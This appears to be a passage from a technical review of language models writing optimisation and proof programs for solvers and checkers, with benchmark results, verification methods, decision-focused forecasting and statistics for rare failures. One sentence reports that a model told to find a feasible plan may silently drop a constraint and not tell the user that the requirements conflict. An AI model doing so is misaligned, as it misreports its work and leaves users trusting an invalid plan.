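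Training on outcomes raised the language model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 42.3% to 60.5%. The same model trained to imitate worked formulations and reference code reached 59.4%, so the cheaper outcome data worked about as well. With a different solver and no retraining, the model trained on outcomes solved 84.8% of the problems in an easy benchmark, while the model trained to imitate solved none.

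*PEARL* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the model use the solver while it writes. In up to eight turns, the model can run a draft program, read the result and revise, or give its final answer. In one production problem, the first draft crashed because a constraint contained a function where the software needed an expression. The model read the error message, corrected the constraint and found the optimal plan. The models in the table all write solver code, and their accuracy is averaged over eight benchmarks with 1,677 problems in total.

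| Model | Consults the solver | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, untrained | No | 22.2% |
| The same model, untrained | Yes | 36.3% |
| The same model after training (PEARL) | Yes | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 685 billion parameters | No | 66.5% |
| GPT-5 | No | 71.4% |

Access to the solver accounts for less than half of the gain, and training for the rest. In a separate comparison, Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways on the same 13,800 problems. The version trained with solver access while writing programs averaged 67.9% across benchmarks, against 57.2% for the version trained only on the results of finished programs. The gap is smaller when the scores are averaged over problems instead (77.8% against 73.0%). Consulting the solver also takes more computation. PEARL generated about 9,900 tokens (word fragments) per problem, against 1,500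 for DeepSeek-V3.2, although each token comes from a far smaller model.

These scores are not comparable with those of Guan and colleagues, who count an answer as correct if it is within 5% of the true value. One of their examples asks for the smallest number of carts that can carry 80 golfers. Golf carts hold four people, pull carts hold one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. The answer is 29. A program that allows fractions of a cart returns 28.6, which is within 5% of 29 and would count as correct.

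### Answering without a solver

A language model can also replace the solver and give the decision directly. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on 200 fully described problems, using a program to check every constraint. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, satisfied all the constraints in 65.0% of the problems and came within 0.1% of the optimum in 30.5%. The feasible answers reached 89 to 96% of the optimal value on average, so most of the difficulty lay in satisfying the constraints. In crew assignment, fewer than 1% of the answers were feasible. In facility location, 85% were feasible, but none was optimal.

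In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that wrote solver programs for 561 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 91.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.8%, compared with 21.5% optimal answers in a separate test where it replied directly. The two tests used different problems, and later models may do better without a solver, but the gap is large.

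Specialised training can narrow this gap. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that answers directly and comes within 1 to 8% of the optimum on seven kinds of hard problem. But a direct answer comes without a proof of how good it is. A solver provides that proof if the language model has written the problem correctly.

Correct programs are not always efficient. Li and colleagues found that the solver took 1.5 to 2.0 times as long on the models' correct programs as on experts' versions of the same problems, though less time than on conventional textbook formulations.

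### An optimal answer to the wrong problem

If the language model leaves out the factory's machine-hour limit, the solver returns 40 of A and 50 of B, with a profit of 2,200. It proves that this plan is optimal for the problem it received. The plan needs 130 machine-hours, but the factory has only 100, and nothing in the loop flags the mistake. The table shows how the loop handles this error and others.

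| Error in the written problem | Result | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined variable in the code | Program crashes | Yes |
| Contract entered as 100 of A instead of 10 | No feasible plan | Yes |
| Machine-hour limit missing | Optimal, 2,200 | No |
| Separate 100-hour limit for each product | Optimal, 2,200 | No |
| Time for A entered as 0.2 hours instead of 2 | Optimal, 2,200 | No |
| Profit minimised instead of maximised | Optimal, 300 | No |

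*OptArgus* (2026) lists errors of these kinds, including shared limits that a model splits into separate ones and business rules that the description only implies.

Training makes undetected errors a larger share of the failures. In Lu and colleagues' model, the share of failures caused by code that did not run fell from 66.2% to 14.3%, and 53.4% of the failures that remained after training were programs that ran but returned the wrong value. Guan and colleagues had people examine 516 problems before and after training. Mistakes in the variables, such as allowing fractions of a cart, fell from 6.6% to 0.8% of problems. Constraint mistakes fell only from 18.0% to 16.1%, and objective mistakes hardly changed. The reward reflects that the final value is wrong, but doesn't identify which constraint caused the error.

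How often errors go unflagged depends on the problems. Among the programs that Li and colleagues ran, the solver reported 4,602 answers as optimal, but 338 of them (7%) were wrong. Peran and colleagues report that, on retail problems with many interacting constraints, DeepSeek-V3.2's programs reached a feasible solution 91.1% of the time but were correct only 0.5% of the time. They also report that feeding error messages back to the model helps only with pure coding errors, which make up 21 to 31% of failures.

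Even a flagged error can mislead the model. If the factory's contracts require 40 of A and 30 of B, no plan is feasible, because these units need 110 machine-hours, which exceeds the limit. *ORPilot* (2026) points out that retrying is counterproductive when the user's requirements conflict. A model told to find a feasible answer may drop the machine-hour limit to get one, when it should tell the user about the conflict.

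### Results on paid projects

*OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most realistic test so far. It gave 11 models the original client documents for 31 tasks from paid consulting projects in ten industries. The models worked as coding agents and could question a simulated client, which supplied business facts but no modelling advice. A hidden program checked the models' solutions against every operational rule, and the team compared them with the solutions that the clients had accepted from human experts.

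Grok 4.6 did best, with 88.4% of its attempts satisfying every rule. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 84.5%, Claude Opus 5 reached 77.4%, and the weakest model reached 45.2%. The feasible solutions averaged 97 to 101% of the quality of the experts' solutions. When infeasible solutions counted as zero, Grok 4.6 scored 86.6 against the experts' 100, and infeasible solutions caused most of this gap.

Errors in coding and delivery were the largest category for only two of the 11 models. Static constraints accounted for 42.7% of Claude Opus 5's errors. For Grok 4.6, 69.0% of the errors concerned the objective or the way the model handled uncertainty.

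The models asked 87 to 98% of their questions before writing any solver code. Depending on the model, 11 to 37% of these early questions led to a confirmed fix of a specific problem. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash asked few questions after it had a first candidate solution, but about 56% of those led to a fix. This comparison favours late questions, because they tend to come up when something specific has gone wrong. The result still suggests that models should go back to the client after seeing a first solution. In the factory, asking whether 130 machine-hours are available would have exposed the missing limit.

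### Testing the written problem

Users of a new optimisation model have no correct answer to compare it with, but they can change the data and see how the optimal value responds. *ReLoop* (2026) sets a number in the problem to an extreme value and flags a possible missing constraint if the optimal value hardly moves. For the strongest language model tested, this check and better error diagnosis together raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1%.

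A correct program can fail this test, because many limits do not affect the best plan. If the factory had 200 machine-hours, cutting them to 150 would not change its profit. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) therefore uses only tests that every correct program must pass. For example, with zero machine-hours the factory cannot fulfil its contract, so the solver must report that no plan is feasible. The program without the limit still returns 2,200 and fails.

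These tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models, while the team's version of the *ReLoop* test wrongly flagged 54.9% of them. The tests detected 56.1% of the main kinds of formulation error that the team planted. They also caught 40.4% of the faulty models whose optimal value was correct, which comparison with a known answer cannot detect.

Li and Hai also prove that such tests must miss some errors. A missing constraint stays hidden if it would not have affected the answer under any of the changes tried. A consistent unit error in one number can also pass. For example, the factory program with 0.2 hours for A becomes infeasible at zero machine-hours, as it should, and responds in the right direction to every other change. A further test, which swaps all the data of two products and requires the same optimal value, can expose the unit error, but only if the products really are interchangeable.

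The guarantee against false alarms also depends on correctly identifying the role of each number, for example that 100 is a capacity and 10 a requirement. When a language model assigned these roles, only 23.2% of the flags on programs with the right value pointed to real defects. A consistency check on the roles removed most of the false alarms.

Language models often write the mathematics first and then the code, so another approach is to check whether the two match. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, do this with an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that meet a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a plan that the code allows and the mathematics forbids, and then for the reverse. If the factory's mathematics includes the machine-hour limit but its code omits it, the search can return 40 of A and 50 of B as a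 counterexample. If the solver proves that no such plan exists in either direction, the two versions allow exactly the same plans. A similar search compares the objectives.

On 3,034 problems, checking and repair raised the share of outputs whose mathematics and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that matched and also had the right answer rose from 25.2% to 40.2%. Nearly half of the final outputs were consistent but wrong, because a requirement missing from both the mathematics and the code causes no mismatch. Zhang and colleagues' system can also test both against the original text, but only for requirements it has translated into logic.

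A correct final value is a fairly good sign that the whole formulation is right, at least on public benchmarks. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) reports a manual review that found hidden modelling errors in only four of 359 programs with correct values. The benchmarks' reference values are less reliable. Peran and colleagues put the error rate in benchmark annotations at 15 to 54%, although Lu and colleagues used cleaned versions of most of their benchmarks.

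### Plans and circuits that a checker can test

Planning uses the second kind of loop. Suppose a language model writes a plan for a warehouse robot to drive to aisle 3, pick up a pallet, drive to the dock and put the pallet down. A plan validator stores a list of facts, such as the robot's position, and each action's preconditions and effects. It goes through the plan one action at a time, checking the preconditions and updating the facts. If the plan leaves out the first drive, the validator rejects the pick-up because the robot is not in aisle 3. It can then return the failed step and the actions possible at that point, which gives the model more information for revising the plan than a bare rejection would.

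A plan that passes the validator will work in the world the definitions describe. If the definition of picking up a pallet has no weight limit, the validator accepts a pallet the robot cannot lift. It also accepts a plan that reaches the wrong goal if the goal is misstated, and it does not check whether the plan is optimal. A validator that runs only before the robot moves cannot react if a forklift later blocks the aisle, whereas a shield can stop unsafe actions during the movement.

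Chip design offers some evidence on how well language models correct output that a checker rejects. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), a language model turns written specifications into formal properties, and a verification tool tests them against the circuit. About two thirds of the specifications passed at the first attempt. With feedback from the tool, the model corrected 59.3% of the syntax failures, but it fully corrected only 20 of the 101 specifications with a property that the tool disproved.

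*SpecLoop* (2026) works in the opposite direction and writes a description of an existing circuit. To check the description, a model rebuilds the circuit from it, and a tool tests whether the two circuits are equivalent. In one example, the description wrongly stated that a counter resets immediately instead of at the next clock tick. The rebuilt circuit behaved differently, so the model corrected the description. The check works because the original circuit is an independent reference. A factory manager's request has no such reference, so only the manager can confirm that the written problem is the intended one.

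### Proof checkers

Mathematical proof is the strongest case for combining a learned model that proposes answers with a classical program that checks them. In a system such as Lean, someone states a theorem in a formal language and the language model writes a proof. A small trusted program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. If a step fails, the model receives an error message or a list of what remains to be proved.

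The proposer can therefore be wrong on nearly every attempt. If one attempt in 1,000 is valid and the attempts are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that 5,000 attempts contain at least one valid proof, which the checker will identify. In 2026, AI systems used this kind of search to produce computer-checked proofs of problems that had been open for decades. Repetition helps far less with the factory problem, because the solver would report an optimal plan whether or not a program included the machine-hour limit. Choosing the most common answer helps only if most of the programs are right.

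The checker does not test whether the formal theorem is the intended one. Suppose someone wants a proof that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal version leaves out the word "primes". The model can then prove the theorem in one line, because every such number n equals 1 + (n − 1), and the checker accepts the proof. Copying a formula from a textbook into Lean can also change its meaning, because Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A theorem with contradictory conditions, such as one about numbers both above 5 and below 3, is true whatever it concludes.

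A reader who wants to rely on a checked proof has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. With an optimisation problem, the reader has to read all of it, because every constraint, unit and coefficient is part of the statement.

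## Rare and expensive errors: pricing them in training and measuring them in tests

Even a correctly written optimisation problem contains unknown numbers, such as tomorrow's demand. A learned model often forecasts them, and the solver then uses the forecasts as if they were exact. Ordinary training penalises forecast errors by size, but errors of the same size can have very different consequences.

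Suppose a delivery company's trucks hold 100 units each, and tomorrow's demand will be 98. Forecasts of 93 and 103 are both off by five units, but the first leads the company to send one truck, which is enough, while the second leads it to send two. Sending too few trucks usually costs more. If demand is 103 and the forecast is 98, three units stay behind, and Hoppe, in *Structured Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the company may need an emergency vehicle and break promises to customers.

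### Training a forecast on the cost of the decision

Decision-focused learning trains the forecasting model on the cost of the decision that follows from its forecast. If a decision w costs cᵀw, the loss to minimise is the regret

cᵀw*(ĉ) − cᵀw*(c),

where c holds the true costs, ĉ the forecast costs, and w*(·) is the solver's decision for given costs. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, give the example of three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. Forecasting 50 minutes for the slowest route does no harm, but forecasting 13 for the fastest sends the driver the wrong way.

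This kind of training can produce deliberately biased forecasts. If a second truck costs 200 and leaving orders behind costs 1,000, the second truck is worth sending whenever the chance of demand above 100 exceeds 20%. A model trained on cost learns to forecast slightly more than 100 on such days, even if the most likely demand is 95.

Biasing the forecasts is unnecessary if costs are linear in the unknown numbers and the model can forecast their averages correctly. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) argues for the method in its title on the grounds that models are often too simple to forecast those averages correctly. In its example, a driver chooses between a route that always costs 1 and a route whose cost depends on a weather variable x. The least-squares fit has the driver switch routes at x = 4, but the right point is about x = 1. A fit with larger forecast errors that switches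 near x = 1 gives nearly optimal decisions.

In this example, it is also more useful to collect observations near x = 1, which improve decisions, than observations above 4, which mostly improve the fit where the choice is already clear. But Liu notes that decision-focused training can need more data than ordinary training when the model is of the right type, because the decision loss discards much of the information in each observation.

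### Gradients from a solver that jumps

Any forecast between 1 and 100 units leads to the same decision, to send one truck, so a small change in the forecast usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The decision jumps when the forecast passes 100. Route choices and linear programs with uncertain costs behave the same way.

A common remedy replaces the regret with a loss called SPO+, which is never smaller than the regret:

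2ĉᵀw*(c) − (2ĉ − c)ᵀw*(2ĉ − c) − cᵀw*(c).

Its gradient is 2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)). Suppose two routes take 10 and 12 minutes and the forecasts are 13 and 11. The driver takes the second route, with a regret of 2 minutes. The solver also picks the second route for 2ĉ − c = (16, 10), so the loss is 6 and the gradient is 2 for the first forecast and −2 for the second. Training therefore lowers the first forecast and raises the second until the second is higher by at least half the true gap, here 1 minute, which leaves a margin against small errors.

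Another remedy adds random noise to the forecast, runs the solver several times and averages the decisions. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 units, the solver sends the second truck in 16% of draws when the forecast is 98 and in 31% when it is 99, so the average decision changes smoothly with the forecast. In a convex problem whose constraints contain the forecast, the solution often moves smoothly without added noise. The gradient then comes from the KKT equations, as it does for a learned MPC cost.

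These methods normally need data on the true costs after the event. Anand, Aarekol and colleagues (2025), in *CORL*, point out that such data are often missing or noisy, and propose tuning an integer program with RL instead. Their proof of concept covers one small example, and it turns the constraints into penalties, so solutions can violate them.

*Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making* (Hoppe, Baty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that keeps the constraints hard. A neural network assigns scores, and a solver picks the feasible action with the highest total score, so even an untrained network produces only feasible actions. During training, adding noise to the scores yields several candidate actions, a critic rates them, and the network moves towards the better ones. On sequential decision problems, the method did up to 92% better than PPO, a standard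 reinforcement learning algorithm, and converged faster. Each update calls the solver several times, so it takes longer to compute.

### Cheaper decisions from less accurate forecasts

*Decision-Focused Learning for Optimal Battery Scheduling Under Load and Photovoltaic Power Uncertainty* (Saleptsis, Mussetta and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on recorded data for a small grid with solar panels, a battery and car chargers. The system fixes the battery schedule a day ahead from forecasts of demand and solar output. The next day, only the connection to the main grid can make up for forecast errors. Demand that the connection cannot cover goes unserved, at a penalty of €4 per kilowatt-hour, against an average purchase price of €0.23.

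The experiments used 320 days for training and 64 for testing, with a 40-kilowatt and an 18-kilowatt connection. The decision-focused models were first trained in the ordinary way, then trained further on operating cost.

| Connection | Training | Average error in demand | Unserved demand | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW | Accuracy | 1.95 kW | 20.4 kWh | €1,887 |
| 40 kW | Decision cost | 2.41 kW | 0 kWh | €1,815 |
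| 18 kW | Accuracy | 1.95 kW | 279.4 kWh | €2,859 |
| 18 kW | Decision cost | 2.10 kW | 33.5 kWh | €1,984 |

Decision-focused training cut the cost by 3.8% with the larger connection and by 30.6% with the smaller one, although its forecasts were less accurate. The model learned to overestimate demand at critical times, which kept more energy in the battery. With the larger connection it was cheaper on only 37.5% of days, so its advantage came from avoiding a few expensive days.

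The size of the saving depends on the penalty. With the smaller connection, the reduction in unserved demand saved €983 in penalties, while all other costs rose by about €108. At a penalty below roughly €0.44 per kilowatt-hour, the accurate forecasts would have been cheaper. Pricing an error also does not rule it out, as 33.5 kilowatt-hours of demand still went unserved.

*The Operational Value of Spatial Dependence in Renewable Forecast Scenarios* (Manoharan, 2026) found that decision-focused training saved 2.82 to 5.19% in a simplified dispatch problem on data from two European grids. In a single training run, a 12% better score on a standard accuracy measure changed the cost by less than 0.1%.

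Decision-focused training takes longer than ordinary training because the solver has to run so often. In a scheduling test by Mandi and colleagues, ordinary training took 36 seconds and decision-focused training took 1,103, or 98 when it cached solutions. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, avoid solver calls during training and report competitive decisions with training times orders of magnitude shorter.

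### Averages that hide the tail

Decision-focused learning usually minimises average regret, which can make the worst cases worse. Mandi and colleagues measured this with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes. At a level of 90%, CVaR averages the worst tenth, so if nine decisions have zero regret and one has a regret of 50, the average is 5 and the CVaR is 50.

In the test problems, some options are good on average but occasionally very bad. In the route problem, some roads cost a tenth of their normal amount 80% of the time and three times their normal amount otherwise. The table gives the CVaR of the regret at the 90% level, which is the mean regret on the worst 10% of the 1,000 test problems.

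| Problem | Data | Trained on accuracy | Trained on average regret | Trained on tail regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | Standard | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Shortest route | Long tail | 5.36 | 11.04 | 4.99 |
| Choosing items for a limited space | Standard | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Choosing items for a limited space | Long tail | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.18 |

On the long-tailed data, training on average regret roughly doubled the tail regret compared with ordinary training. Training on the tail fixed this, and on standard data it made no difference. These results don't include average regret, so it is unclear how much the protection worsens performance on ordinary days.

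The tail version changes only how much each training example counts. It multiplies the gradient for an example with loss ℓ by

1/(1 + exp(−β(ℓ/η − 1))),

where η is the loss that a tenth of the current batch exceeds and β sets how sharp the cut-off is. With β = 10, an example at half the threshold has a weight below 1%, one at the threshold has 50%, and one at twice the threshold nearly 100%. The solver runs once per decision in use, as before, whereas robust and stochastic methods solve a harder problem each time.

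Low tail regret does not guarantee a low risk of disaster. In another example from Mandi and colleagues, one route always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and 5 minutes otherwise. The first has a tail regret of 25 minutes, because it misses the rare fast trip, and the second only 10. An ambulance service that cares about its slowest trips should still choose the first.

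CVaR at the 90% level can also be small even when a very rare error is large. If one run in 10,000 causes a loss of 10,000 and the others cause none, the average loss is 1 and the 90% CVaR is 10. The CVaR reaches 1,000 only at the 99.9% level. In constrained RL, a limit of 1 on the expected loss per run allows both this policy and one that loses exactly 1 every time.

Raising the level requires data that contain the disaster. A set of 800 training examples, the size Mandi and colleagues used, has only an 8% chance of including a 1-in-10,000 event. Their guarantee for the true tail regret also weakens as the level rises. With 800 examples and 95% confidence, one of its error terms alone is 43% of the largest possible loss at the 90% level. At the 99% level, that term is more than four times the largest possible loss, so the guarantee gives no useful limit.

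### The break-even error rate

Suppose a learned component gains g per decision compared with the classical layer, and with probability p makes an error that costs C and that the classical layer would have avoided. The average gain is g − pC, so the component pays only if

p < g/C.

With g = 1 and C = 10,000, the error rate must be below 1 in 10,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without an error, the rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result called the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if there are no errors, and about 47,000 if there is one.

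A good component can fail such a test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than necessary, it has only a 74% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure.

A classical layer can make the test much smaller by reducing C. If a fallback or a proven robustness bound caps the loss at 10, the component can acceptably fail in up to a tenth of decisions, and 30 trials without a failure are enough. So a few hundred test queries can justify a learned database component whose regressions slow queries by only seconds, if a time limit stops the worst ones.

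### Small tests

Most hardware tests of learned controllers are too small to measure rare failures. The robot arm whose filter kept it off the obstacle in all 20 trials could still have a collision rate of up to 14%. Simulated tests are larger, but the humanoid robot's two safety violations in 4,096 runs are still compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 650.

Romero and colleagues report success rates on the real racing drone of 85.7% for the network-only policy and 87.5% for the hybrid, which would match 6 of 7 and 7 of 8 flights. If those are the counts, each design crashed once, and the 95% confidence intervals are 42–99.6% and 47–99.7%. Telling apart two designs whose true success rates differed by this little would take about 5,700 flights of each.

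Large differences take fewer trials to detect. In the puddle trials, all four runs with learned MPC weights finished and all four with fixed weights ended in a spin. If the weights made no difference, this split would occur by chance only once in 70 times.

### Shared causes and weak baselines

Both of Romero and colleagues' designs finished every simulated run from 64 starting positions. If the simulator matched the real drone, those runs would put the crash rate below about 5%, but on the real drone it was around one in seven or eight for both designs. Even a million more simulated runs would reduce only the statistical error, not any error in the aerodynamic model, which stays the same whatever the starting position.

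Shared causes of failure matter most where one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 decisions and its safety check misses one in 1,000 of them. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through once in a million decisions. But if both depend on the same camera, and low sun blinds it and makes both fail once in 10,000 decisions, the true rate is about 100 times higher. Testing in a simulator without glare will give the lower figure.

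Trials can also share a cause because they come from the same period. A heating controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 30,000 decisions in about 312 days, but those days include only one winter.

The choice of baseline can favour either design. Romero and colleagues tuned the amount of exploration for both learned designs but describe no tuning of the conventional MPC, which failed in every windy run partly because of the time-optimal trajectory it had to follow. Training with random gusts might also have narrowed the network-only policy's gap to the hybrid.

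The forecasting studies have a similar gap. Saleptsis and colleagues did not test adding a safety margin to an accurate demand forecast, a simple way to avoid the same expensive errors. Manoharan subtracted a margin from each renewable forecast but fixed it at one standard deviation. A tuned margin might have achieved part of the saving from decision-focused training.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer trials

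Importance sampling tests dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then corrects the estimated failure rate for this. Suppose a drone crashes only in strong gusts, which affect one flight in 1,000, and a tenth of those flights end in a crash. The overall crash rate is 1 in 10,000, so ordinary testing needs about a million flights to record 100 crashes. A thousand flights in strong gusts would also produce about 100, enough to estimate the overall rate to within about 20%.

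If condition x occurs with frequency p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, each failure under x counts p(x)/q(x) times. For example, if strong gusts occur in 0.1% of flights in use and in half of the test flights, each crash in a strong gust counts 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 times.

The estimate relies on knowing how often strong gusts occur and on the drone not crashing in calm air. A thousand calm flights without a crash show only that the crash rate in those conditions is below 0.3%, a limit 30 times the rate the test was meant to measure.

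Splitting breaks a rare failure into more common steps. A simulator saves every run that comes within a metre of an obstacle, restarts many runs from those saved states, and repeats this at smaller distances until some collide. If there are four stages and one run in ten passes each, the collision rate is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per stage, the typical error is about 19% under ideal conditions, while ordinary simulation would need about 280,000 runs for the same precision. Splitting works only for failures that develop through near misses, because a sudden failure, such as a camera going blind, has no intermediate states to save.

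An optimiser can also search for conditions that make the system fail. This often finds faults quickly, and engineers can add the failure cases to the training data. The search does not give a failure rate, because it selects conditions by how much harm they cause, regardless of how often they occur.
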